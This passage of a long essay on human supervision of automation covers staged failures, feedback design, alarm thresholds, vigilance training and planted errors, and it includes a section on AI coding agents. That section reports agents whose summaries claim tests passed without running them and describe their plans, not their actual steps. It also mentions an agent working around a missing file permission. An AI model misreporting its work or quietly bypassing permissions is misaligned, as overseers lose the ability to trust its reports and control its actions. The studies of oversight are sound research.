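Overall, nine of those meeting their first failure (20 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of those meeting their second (5 per cent). In an exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large was about 5 per cent. The result is more convincing alongside the other Berlin experiments than on its own.

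The early failure also changed people's behaviour for longer than it changed their trust. Their trust ratings fell sharply and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not slip back in that time. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among people who had not yet seen the aid fail. An employer who surveyed their trust would have learned little about how carefully they were checking.

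The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either novices or experts. This bias produces both omission and commission errors. The Berlin results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since staged failures greatly reduced the errors they resembled but some people kept making them.

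### Long experience without trouble

Most supervisors get to know a machine by using it, and they rarely see a reliable one fail. Manzey and colleagues describe how this could gradually make people careless. Each correct result raises their trust, so they check less, and checking less causes no visible problems while the machine keeps working.

In data from Manzey and colleagues, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks among people who had seen no failure, but their checking of the necessary readings did not fall significantly. People who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than people who had received five. But the sessions lasted two hours at most, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects of experience normally develop over months or years.

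Evidence about longer experience is less direct. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. That fits the idea that trouble-free use makes people rely on machines, but pilots also differ from students in training and in the quality of the automation they have used.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh varied the length of training. After ten minutes of manual practice, 120 non-pilots practised with an automated flight simulation for either 30 or 60 minutes. The automation had low, moderate or high reliability. They emphasise the effect of reliability, which made people more complacent when it was high and constant, as in the experiments on competing tasks. We can't infer much from an extra half-hour of practice about the effects of working for months with a machine that almost never fails.

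Staging failures can correct for this, but staging too many could make people think the machine is less reliable than it is. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid missed one fault in five during training. If the real aid misses one in 1,000, a trainee who takes the training as typical will overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 200. Under the square-root rule for checking, that trainee would check about 14 times as often as is worthwhile, and might decide the aid is not worth having. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

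The Berlin researchers staged two failures in the missed-alarm experiment and one early failure in the experiment with 88 students, so their results don't show how many staged failures would be too many. A trainer can reduce the risk by using staged failures only to teach supervisors what a failure looks like and how to respond. The plant's records are a much better guide to how often failures happen, so the trainer can use those to teach frequency.

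### When the machine changes

All this knowledge is about a particular version of a machine. An airliner's automation may stay much the same for decades, but companies often replace AI models within months. After an update, a supervisor may not know which parts of their experience still apply.

After an update, earlier trouble-free hours lose much of their value as evidence. By the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to the temperature sensor, a supervisor who works 160 hours between monthly updates can never use experience of the current version alone to rule out a failure every 53 hours. The older hours still count if the update did not change the relevant part of the system, but the supervisor needs to know that it didn't.

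Learning how the new version behaves also takes time. If supervisors needed the three months that many pilots reported, they would never become fully comfortable with a system that changed every two months. Small updates probably take less time to learn because they leave most behaviour as it was, but they can still be dangerous if they change a rule that the supervisor relies on without thinking.

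Habits from an earlier system can also persist and mislead operators on a new one. On flight 214, the captain disconnected the autopilot but did not then trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column. Because he was already pulling hard, he was less likely to feel the extra force as the speed dropped. According to Rosenkrans, the investigators suggested that he may have carried this habit over from the Airbus A320, which he had not needed to trim by hand.

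The Berlin experiments suggest that a supervisor's knowledge of an aid could become misleading when the aid is updated, though none of them tested this by changing the aid partway through. If the lessons people learn from failures are both narrow and lasting, a supervisor who learned that the old version sometimes failed to raise an alarm may keep watching for silent faults after the developer has fixed the problem, and may accept wrong diagnoses that only the new version gives. Developers could help by rerunning known failures on each new version and telling supervisors which results have changed, although this would not reveal kinds of failure that nobody had seen before.

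## What the machine should tell its supervisor

Training teaches supervisors how a machine usually behaves, but during a shift they also need system feedback, which is information from the machine about what it is doing now. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback causes the problems people blame on too much automation. He accepted that automatic equipment leaves crews out of touch, but thought it could do the same work without this effect if it kept them informed.

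### Norman's cases

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. In Norman's account, the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet in a vertical dive before the pilots recovered it.

In a luckier case, the flight engineer of a three-engine airliner noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling although all the engines were drawing from a different one. The captain sent the engineer to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the aircraft was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

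The autopilot had been turning that wheel to keep the wings level, so all three crew members could have seen how much it was correcting. Nobody noticed until the engineer's remark made the captain look. Norman later took part in an informal rerun in a NASA simulator, where the flight engineer again failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident.

Norman's thought experiment compares two captains. One hands control to an autopilot, which silently corrects for a failing engine or leaking fuel. The other hands control to a first officer, who flies by hand and would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Both captains have delegated the flying, but the second one learns about the problem much earlier.

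He also describes a 1979 crash in which automation played no part. A commuter aircraft came in too low at Cape Cod, and the captain didn't answer the first officer's warnings. The captain rarely answered anyway, so the first officer didn't realise that he was incapacitated and possibly dead. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Missing feedback from either a colleague or a machine can evidently leave a pilot unaware of a problem.

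Norman thought designers left out feedback because the automation works without it. A designer who is asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft's wings level has finished the job once the wings stay level. Such a device is intelligent enough to take over the routine work, but not to handle every abnormality or communicate with the crew about its difficulties. Norman concluded that automation should become either more or less intelligent.

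### How correction hides a growing fault

Bainbridge had warned six years earlier that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, as the controller did with the clogging filter. She recommended that automatic systems also monitor what they control for unusual changes, and that they fail obviously. A gradual decline is harder for a supervisor to notice, although engineers often admire systems that get worse gradually.

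Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft off course, and countering it takes an additional 1 per cent of the controls' full range each minute. The autopilot can use up to 20 per cent of that range. The crew's display could show only the aircraft's heading, or it could also show how much of the range the autopilot is using and notify them when it reaches 5 per cent.

| Minutes since the fault began | Autopilot's correction | Heading | Effort display |
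|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Normal | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | Normal | Notice: correction unusually large |
| 12 | 12% | Normal | 12% and rising |
| 20 | 20% | Normal | At the limit |
| 21 | 20% | Starting to drift | At the limit |

The heading looks normal for 20 minutes. A crew with the effort display has 15 minutes' warning, because:

warning time = (limit − notice level) ÷ growth rate

A fault that grows ten times as fast leaves the crew only a minute and a half, while one that grows a tenth as fast leaves two and a half hours, long enough for a busy crew to forget the notice. A designer could instead base the notice on the time remaining, which is the unused correction divided by the growth rate. This would give the same warning time for most slow faults, but gusts of wind would make the growth rate hard to estimate over a short period.

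Gusts also limit how early the notice can come. Setting the threshold at 2 per cent would give the crew three more minutes' warning, but if ordinary turbulence often needs a 3 per cent correction, they would get notices all day and learn to ignore them.

The effort display also shows pilots how much effort they will have to supply if they take over. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot after 12 minutes has to supply the missing 12 per cent immediately, but one who has seen only the normal heading might expect the aircraft to fly straight.

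### Five kinds of feedback

A machine can give its supervisor at least five kinds of information.

| Feedback | Question it answers | At the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| State | What is happening? | The reactor is at its target temperature |
| Effort | How much correction does that take? | The steam valve is 70% open, compared with the usual 40% |
| Intention | What will the machine do next, and why? | It will raise the target at midnight for the new product |
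| Limits | When will it stop coping? | The valve will be fully open in about 20 minutes |
| Recent changes | What has changed since I last looked? | The valve has been opening steadily since two o'clock |

Designers most readily display a machine's current state, but an accurate display of state can leave out what the operator needs to know. In both of Norman's autopilot cases, the crew needed to know how hard the autopilot was working. On Asiana flight 214, the display showed that the autothrottle was in hold mode, but the captain needed to know that mode's limit, which was that the autothrottle would not maintain the plane's speed.

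Effort can also reveal a faulty reading. If the temperature sensor drifts and reads too low, the displayed temperature looks normal, but the steam valve is open further than usual for this product. The display should show the usual valve setting beside the current one, so that the operator can see the difference and has a reason to check the sensor.

### Why single-threshold alarms serve badly

Norman's example of how not to inform people is the usual alarm, which sounds when a single instrument's reading crosses a fixed value. Alarms that seem reasonable individually can together produce frequent false alarms. If a plant has 200 alarms and each sounds falsely once in 200 hours, the operator hears a false alarm every hour on average. If a real fault also occurs once in 200 hours and sets off one alarm, only one alarm in 201 is genuine.

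A single fault often sets off several alarms. A clogged filter could raise the pressure, reduce the flow and change the temperature, producing three alarms that don't identify the filter as the cause. Bainbridge thought large plants needed alarms, preferably with some analysis of what they mean together, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse the operator.

A fixed alarm threshold also has to suit every condition. If it is tight enough for steady running, the alarm will sound throughout a product changeover, but loosening it for the changeover will make the alarm sound late during steady running. A computer can adjust the threshold as the process moves through its stages, but Bainbridge pointed out that the operator still has to notice when the computer is wrong.

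In the aircraft example, a heading alarm would sound only after the autopilot could no longer correct the heading. It would be useful as a last resort, and people need a sound to alert them to rare events. But the problem would already be urgent by then, and the crew needed to know about it while it was still growing.

Norman wanted machines to give continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the conversation of a good crew, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build this. Programming an autopilot to report unusual control movements would be easy, but the next fault would involve a different system, which those reports wouldn't cover. Existing attempts at richer feedback were intrusive and annoying.

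### Tests of better displays

Later experiments have tested parts of this idea. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked whether supervisors understand a controller better if they can feel its commands. An experimenter, standing in for the automation, used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets. Ten participants watched the screen and had to identify which target the experimenter was following.

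The joystick's position set the cursor's speed. Someone following a target pushes the joystick further when the cursor is further away, so the command contains information about the aim:

estimated target position = cursor position + joystick position ÷ *K*

Here *K* is how strongly the controller reacts to a gap. In a simulation, this estimate had about 30 per cent less error than one based on the cursor's position alone, so feedback on effort can also reveal intention.

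| What the participant had | Correct target | Delay in following a switch | Experimenter's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 86.6% of the time | 0.61 seconds | 1.15 |
| Screen and sight of the moving joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds | 1.57 |
| Screen and a hand on the moving joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds | 1.45 |

Only the difference in accuracy between feeling and seeing the joystick was statistically significant. The experimenter tracked the targets least accurately when the joystick was visible, which may explain some of that difference. The experimenter was most accurate when participants had only the screen, which may hide some of the benefit of touch. Participants said they ignored the sight of the joystick or found it distracting, much as the airline crew overlooked the control wheel.

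Supervisors who have been away from their screens need feedback on recent changes. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) reports an experiment with a simulated ship that a computer holds in position with thrusters. Twenty-two students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship from its operation. In half the scenarios, they spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. An aid sometimes put an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen significantly.

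| | Correct responses | Rated mental effort (0–150) |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no aid | 80% | 50 |
| No interruption, with aid | 70% | 53 |
| Interruption, no aid | 58% | 79 |
| Interruption, with aid | 78% | 67 |

After an interruption, the aid restored participants' accuracy to about the level of people who had watched throughout, but not their speed. Interrupted participants took 26.4 seconds to respond correctly without the aid and 23.9 seconds with it, compared with 14.6 seconds for uninterrupted participants without it. The small gain in speed was significant only in a one-sided test. The arrows showed what had changed, but participants still had to remember what they had been doing and work out what the changes meant.

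The aid did not help people who had not been interrupted. They were less accurate with it, which could be chance, but some complained that the arrows gave them more to attend to. A designer could therefore show the changes only when the supervisor returns from an interruption.

Researchers call a display "transparent" when it shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Participants in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) used automated advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lighter workload when transparency was higher. Reviews have found that transparency can improve people's use of automation without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

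The average effect of transparency may not be a useful measure. In the ship experiment, the arrows raised accuracy by 20 percentage points after an interruption and lowered it by 10 without one. The average gain of 5 points was not statistically significant and describes neither situation. Studies of transparency also differ in what they display, and there is little reason to expect a statement of the machine's goals to have the same effect as a warning about its limits.

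### Whether feedback is enough

Norman's cases show that poor feedback can put people out of the loop, but not that good feedback would keep a passive supervisor in it. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, people who let the program choose the route knew the facts about it but understood them less well than people who chose for themselves.

A defender of Norman could reply that the program gave poor feedback about its reasons. The experiment can't settle this, because it varied how much people decided and not how much the program explained. A better test would vary both. If Norman is right, passive supervisors with good feedback should recover from a failure as well as people who had made the decisions themselves. Norman planned a formal experiment on the autopilot and the talking first officer, which would have tested part of this.

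Until someone runs such a test, his thesis is most convincing for slow, hidden faults. The 747's crew knew how to fly with a weak engine and mainly needed to know about it sooner. The thesis is less convincing when the supervisor has to understand a complicated situation, because people can receive information without thinking about it. Bainbridge noted that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

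Good feedback can reduce the work of checking. If a display cuts the effort of each check to a quarter, the square-root rule halves the best interval between checks, so each fault lasts half as long on average before the supervisor finds it. A display can also record what changed while the supervisor was away, so they don't have to rely on memory, and it can give them more time.

Feedback can't replace practice, because a pilot who learns 15 minutes early that the autopilot is near its limit still has to fly the aircraft afterwards. A machine also can't report a fault that its sensors and software don't detect, although a knowledgeable supervisor may infer one from signs such as unusual effort. And if the whole failure takes two seconds, even perfect feedback comes too late for a person to use.

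### What AI agents report about their work

AI agents can now comment on their work in fluent English, as Norman wanted. A coding agent typically leaves three records.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final summary | The model writes it after the work | The claimed result | Omits most of the actions |
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it during the work | Intentions and reasons | May not reflect what determined the answer |
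| Action log | The surrounding software records each action | What the agent did, including failed attempts | Long and tiring to read |

Like the control wheel in the fuel-leak case, the action log is an accurate record that people easily overlook. The summary is more like the first officer's remarks, except that the agent may leave out something important.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' summaries with their logs in 5,851 sessions. Agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims about them. On average, a summary covered about 9 per cent of the actions. Much of that omission is sensible, because a summary of every action would be as long as the log. Unsupported claims are more serious. One agent reported that all tests passed when its log showed searches through the test files but no test run.

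Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when agents departed from their plans, their summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Part of this trend comes from how they measured it. Their index compares how much of the summary's sequence of actions appears in the plan with how much appears in the log. If the agent followed the plan exactly, the log contains the whole plan, so the summary can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and the index can't be positive. The study therefore gives weaker evidence that agents misdescribe departures from their plans than its correlation of 0.55 suggests.

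Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides using summaries, the developers set controls in advance, planned jointly with the agent and monitored it as it worked. These records take effort to check, and a supervisor who makes the effort may still miss an error.

People checking an AI's reasoning can miss omissions more often than other errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether its reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69 per cent of explanations with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those that omitted an important step. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations. Confident wording made them less likely to report errors.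 Omissions are probably hard to spot in any field, because the reader has to think of what should be there, though moral judgements are very different from computer code.

People may not prefer the format that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants six formats for a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often. But participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found raw traces more demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations.

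Better displays can make action logs much easier to use. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered questions about what an agent had done and where it went wrong. They got 95 per cent right with the diagram and 76 per cent with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

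*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit when people had to judge whether an agent's answer was correct. The agent used a web browser to answer questions. A redesigned display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 with the new one.

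The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. Participants caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the original. The new display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong.

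Participants in the two studies had different tasks. Yan and colleagues asked questions whose answers were in the log, so a clearer display could help people find them. Judging an agent's final answer may require knowing about a web page the agent never opened or a test it never ran. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

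Supervisors can also accept a wrong answer because the steps behind it look reasonable. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people given a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers, while those given a list of requirements and assumptions recognised 65 per cent. However, those given the list took longer, and the tasks differed between the displays. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps seemed logical.

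Agents could tell users more about how hard they are working and what limits they run into. Yan and colleagues describe an agent without permission to write files that tried to pass a whole document through a single command, which failed. If the workaround had succeeded, the user might never have learned about the missing permission, just as the 747's crew did not learn about the engine while the autopilot could still correct for it. A useful summary would list failed attempts, workarounds, assumptions and anything the agent could not find.

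Such a list would have helped with one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three then found the correct answer.

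## Telling supervisors how well they are supervising

In a real job, the three participants who overlooked the estimated youth price would probably never have learned of their mistake. Supervisors need performance feedback, which tells them how well they detect and correct problems, but the job rarely provides it.

### Why supervisors learn so little from the job

An operator who skips a sensor check usually sees no consequence, because the sensor was working anyway, whereas a driver who steers badly soon sees the car leave its lane. Suppose two operators let the reactor's controller run all night without intervening. One compares the gauges every hour and finds nothing wrong, while the other watches films. The log and the product are the same either way, so the second operator has no reason to change and the manager cannot tell the two apart.

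When faults do occur, supervisors hear about their successes more often than their failures. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 faults, and 10 of the 40 missed ones later come to light, the reviewer knows of 70 faults and seems to have caught 86 per cent of them. In general:

apparent detection rate = *h* ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)*v*)

Here *h* is the true detection rate and *v* is the share of missed faults that come to light. If no missed faults come to light, any reviewer who catches at least one fault appears to have caught them all. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 people accepted plausible work from AI agents without evaluating it thoroughly, and realised this only afterwards.

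### Knowledge of results

Psychologists call feedback on a person's own performance "knowledge of results". It is easy to provide in a vigilance experiment, because the researchers know which events were signals. Szalma (1997), in *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance*, reviews decades of studies in which this feedback made detection faster and more accurate. In several of them, including experiments by Earl Wiener in the 1960s, some of the benefit remained after the feedback stopped. Wiener argued in 1967 that training with feedback on one watchkeeping task would also help with another.

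Szalma tested that idea with 96 students, who watched 720 brief flashes on a screen over 24 minutes. About 26 of the flashes were signals. In two versions of the task, the signal was a mismatch between two marks. In the third, it was a dot further from a disc than usual, so students had to remember the usual distance. Half the students heard a recorded voice say "correct", "false alarm" or "miss". The others heard "save" after every response, right or wrong. Fifteen minutes later, everyone spent 32 minutes on one of the mismatch tasks without feedback.

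People can catch more signals by distinguishing them better or by reporting more doubtful cases, so researchers measure sensitivity (*d′*) separately from caution (*c*). Judging by Szalma's statistics, feedback raised sensitivity by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would make a typical student with feedback more sensitive than about 77 per cent of those without it. Caution rose by about twice as much, mainly in the mismatch tasks.

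Greater caution can cancel out the benefit of sharper perception. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

hit rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 events, using invented values of *d′* and *c*.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Caution, *c* | 0 | 0.5 |
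| Hits among 36 signals | 32 | 30 |
| False alarms among 964 other events | 102 | 22 |

This watcher has become much better at telling signals from other events, but catches two fewer signals. That would be worthwhile if each false alarm shut down a production line, but not if each miss could cause an explosion. What the feedback reports may affect the balance between misses and false alarms. Szalma cites a 1985 study by Dittmar, Warm and Dember in which feedback about false alarms made people more cautious, while feedback about hits or misses made them more ready to respond.

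The improvement in sensitivity lasted into the second session for students who had trained on either mismatch task. Those who had trained on the memory task did not do significantly better than students without feedback, which is evidence against Wiener's view. But their scores fell between the other groups' scores, and 16 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. At a chemical plant, practice at spotting a disagreement between two gauges might do little to help an operator notice that one pressure is higher than usual.

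Sensitivity also declined during the second session in every group, so the earlier training did not prevent the vigilance decrement. A test 15 minutes after training can't show whether the benefit would last for weeks. Szalma, Daly and colleagues (2018), in *Training for vigilance on the move*, found that the training also worked, at least in the short term, for students and soldiers in a more realistic setting, a first-person video game.

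Researchers still disagree about whether feedback works by informing people or by motivating them. In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) tested both kinds of feedback on 119 students who watched for certain pairs of digits for half an hour. One group saw the words "hit", "miss" or "false alarm" and their response times in milliseconds. Another saw a happy face after a hit and an angry one after a mistake. Compared with students who got no feedback, only the first group responded faster, and neither group was more accurate.

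Diaz and Hancock conclude that information matters more than motivation. But the students who saw the faces did not report feeling more motivated than the others, so the experiment hardly tested whether motivation matters. The task may also have been too easy to show a gain in accuracy from feedback, since detection improved over the half-hour even without it.

### Planted threats in airport screening

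Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which faults a supervisor has missed. An employer can work around this by planting known faults. Schwaninger and Wales note that the idea is older than airport screening, and that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many airports now do this with a system called threat image projection.

The system stores X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, and adds one to the image of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button. If the object is a planted image, a message says so immediately, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes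 another message, which appears when a screener fails to respond to a planted image in time.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues ran the largest test of these scores in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores on planted images were one standard deviation higher had about 46 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. Compared with the average success rate of 79 per cent, that would mean a rate of about 85 per cent.

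The scores therefore give some indication of a screener's ability to find real objects. They are not strictly a forecast, because Buser and colleagues averaged scores on planted images from up to six months before and after each covert test. Staff also discussed each result with the screeners involved, which could have changed how those screeners worked afterwards.

The average score rose over the four years, but this doesn't establish that planted images make screeners better, because there was no comparison group without them. Screeners may have improved through experience or training, or may simply have learned to recognise the pictures. Each of the airport's two image libraries showed about 250 objects from four angles, and an average screener would have seen each object more than once a year.

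Planted threats can also be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search images from an airport's system. In about one planted image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. This raised the overall detection rate by about one percentage point, whereas excluding the simplest bags lowered it by about ten. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of planted threats should expect to find a smaller share of real ones.

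The feedback can mislead the screener too. Suppose one bag in a million contains a real bomb and the system plants threats in 2.9 per cent of bags, as it did at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. There would then be 29,000 planted threats for every real bomb. A screener who presses the button and learns that there is no planted image might conclude that the bag is safe, and would nearly always be right. Staff must then search or test the bag, so they do not have to rely on that judgement. Buser and colleagues also recommend frequent covert tests, so that screeners expect some threats to be real.

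### How many tests a score needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, a score of 80 per cent. The true rate could be quite different, because another 20 errors might have been easier or harder. One standard formula for the 95 per cent interval, where *p* is the score, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

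The table gives the interval for the same score with different numbers of tests, and how long those tests take to collect at one planted error per working day.

| Caught | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 4 weeks |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 20 weeks |
| 320 of 400 | 76–84% | 80 weeks |

Small samples are especially unfair when an employer sets a pass mark. If 50 reviewers all catch exactly 80 per cent of errors in the long run and each takes 20 tests, about four will score below 70 per cent and three or four will score 95 per cent or more, purely by chance. The employer might retrain the first group and give the second a bonus, although all 50 are equally good.

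Buser and colleagues approached the same problem through reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has reliability:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many tests. At the airport, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 planted images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Scores had risen towards the maximum by then, so there was less difference between screeners to measure. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.9 in the last half-year would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any of them saw.

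### Planted errors in AI output

The dangerous command that Anthropic showed its testers was a planted error, and researchers have used similar tests in medicine. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the errors in each, so overall they corrected the faulty drafts at most 35 per cent of the time.

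Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that these doctors scored significantly lower than the others.

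The difference in scores doesn't measure how often the doctors accepted an error. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases and the other group on only three, so even a doctor who recognised every planted error would have had less help than the comparison group.

A study of mammograms compared doctors with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 60 test cases included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that false-negative suggestions reduced radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, from 71 to 39 per cent. If those figures refer to the 14 false negatives, the typical radiologist found five or six cancers instead of ten. Radiologists also spent less time on the images in these cases.

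These studies measure what reviewers catch, but not whether regular feedback would help them catch more. The closest evidence comes from a programming course. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) followed 917 students who asked an AI model to write short programs. If a program passed a set of hidden tests, the system had the model write five faulty versions and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. Students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, but not which bugs were deliberate.

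When the first program in a session had a planted bug, students resolved it in their next step 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent for the AI's own bugs. Students who edited the code themselves typically changed 4 characters to fix a planted bug and 24 to fix one of the AI's own. The method makes such a difference likely, because a planted bug is a small change to a correct program, while one of the AI's own may come from misunderstanding the whole task. An employer that planted only small slips could therefore greatly overestimate how well its reviewers handle real errors. Planting mistakes that the AI has made before would be more realistic.

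Many students said the exercise made them more careful. But everyone in the study received planted bugs, so without a comparison group we can't tell whether they became better reviewers. Students could also see from the tests that a program was faulty, so they practised finding and repairing a bug they knew existed rather than noticing that something was wrong.

A workplace that plants errors to test its reviewers needs a safe way to withdraw any they miss. At an airport, the planted threat exists only on the screen. In a hospital, software could block an erroneous message before it reaches the patient. But a false temperature reading in a live chemical plant might lead an operator to open a valve, so tests of that kind belong in a simulator.

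### Trust and surveillance

Like failures staged in training, planted errors can make a system look less reliable than it is. Telling reviewers about each planted error right after their decision, as airports do, lets them leave it out when they judge how reliable the system is.

Secret tests could also damage trust in the employer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers altered 30 per cent of an AI's recommendations without telling the radiologists. Researchers can explain the deception after a short experiment, but staff who discovered the same practice at work might start to doubt all the advice they received. A test can be useful without being secret. Airport screeners, for example, know that the system tests them, but not when the next planted image will appear.

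The tests can still do harm when screeners know about them. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores, so screeners have a reason to work for the score. They can learn to recognise artificial-looking images, or press the button whenever they are in doubt. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the score counted only hits and misses, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100 per cent. Measuring false alarms as well would stop screeners from benefiting this way, but they would still have an incentive to memorise the pictures.

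Constant assessment may also be harder on some people than others. In *Training for Vigilance*, Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006) compared feedback on hits, misses, false alarms and all three together. The effect on stress depended on how optimistic or pessimistic people were.

*Looks Fine to Me* recorded participants' gaze and physiological signals as they supervised an AI agent. An employer could use similar equipment to look for inattention, but would then be monitoring people's bodies throughout the working day. Planted errors are less intrusive because they record only a person's decisions about occasional test items.

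An employer can also learn a lot without ranking individual reviewers. If 50 reviewers each receive 20 planted errors and together catch 800 of the 1,000, the 95 per cent interval for the group's detection rate on such errors is about 77 to 82 per cent. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness in the review process. Managers could see only the total, and reviewers could still see their own results privately.

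## How supervisors become alienated from their work

A supervisor can catch nearly every error planted as a test and still think the job is pointless. For example, a night operator at a chemical plant may read every gauge on time but feel that the computer runs the reactor and that anyone could do the job. Detection scores would not measure these feelings, so researchers who study how people experience their work rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires.

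### From Marx to the oil refinery

In manuscripts from 1844, Karl Marx argued that capitalism alienates workers from what they make, because someone else owns it, and from the work itself, because someone else directs it. He thought this also separated them from other people and from their own human nature. For Marx, alienation depended on who controlled the work, so a contented worker could still be alienated.

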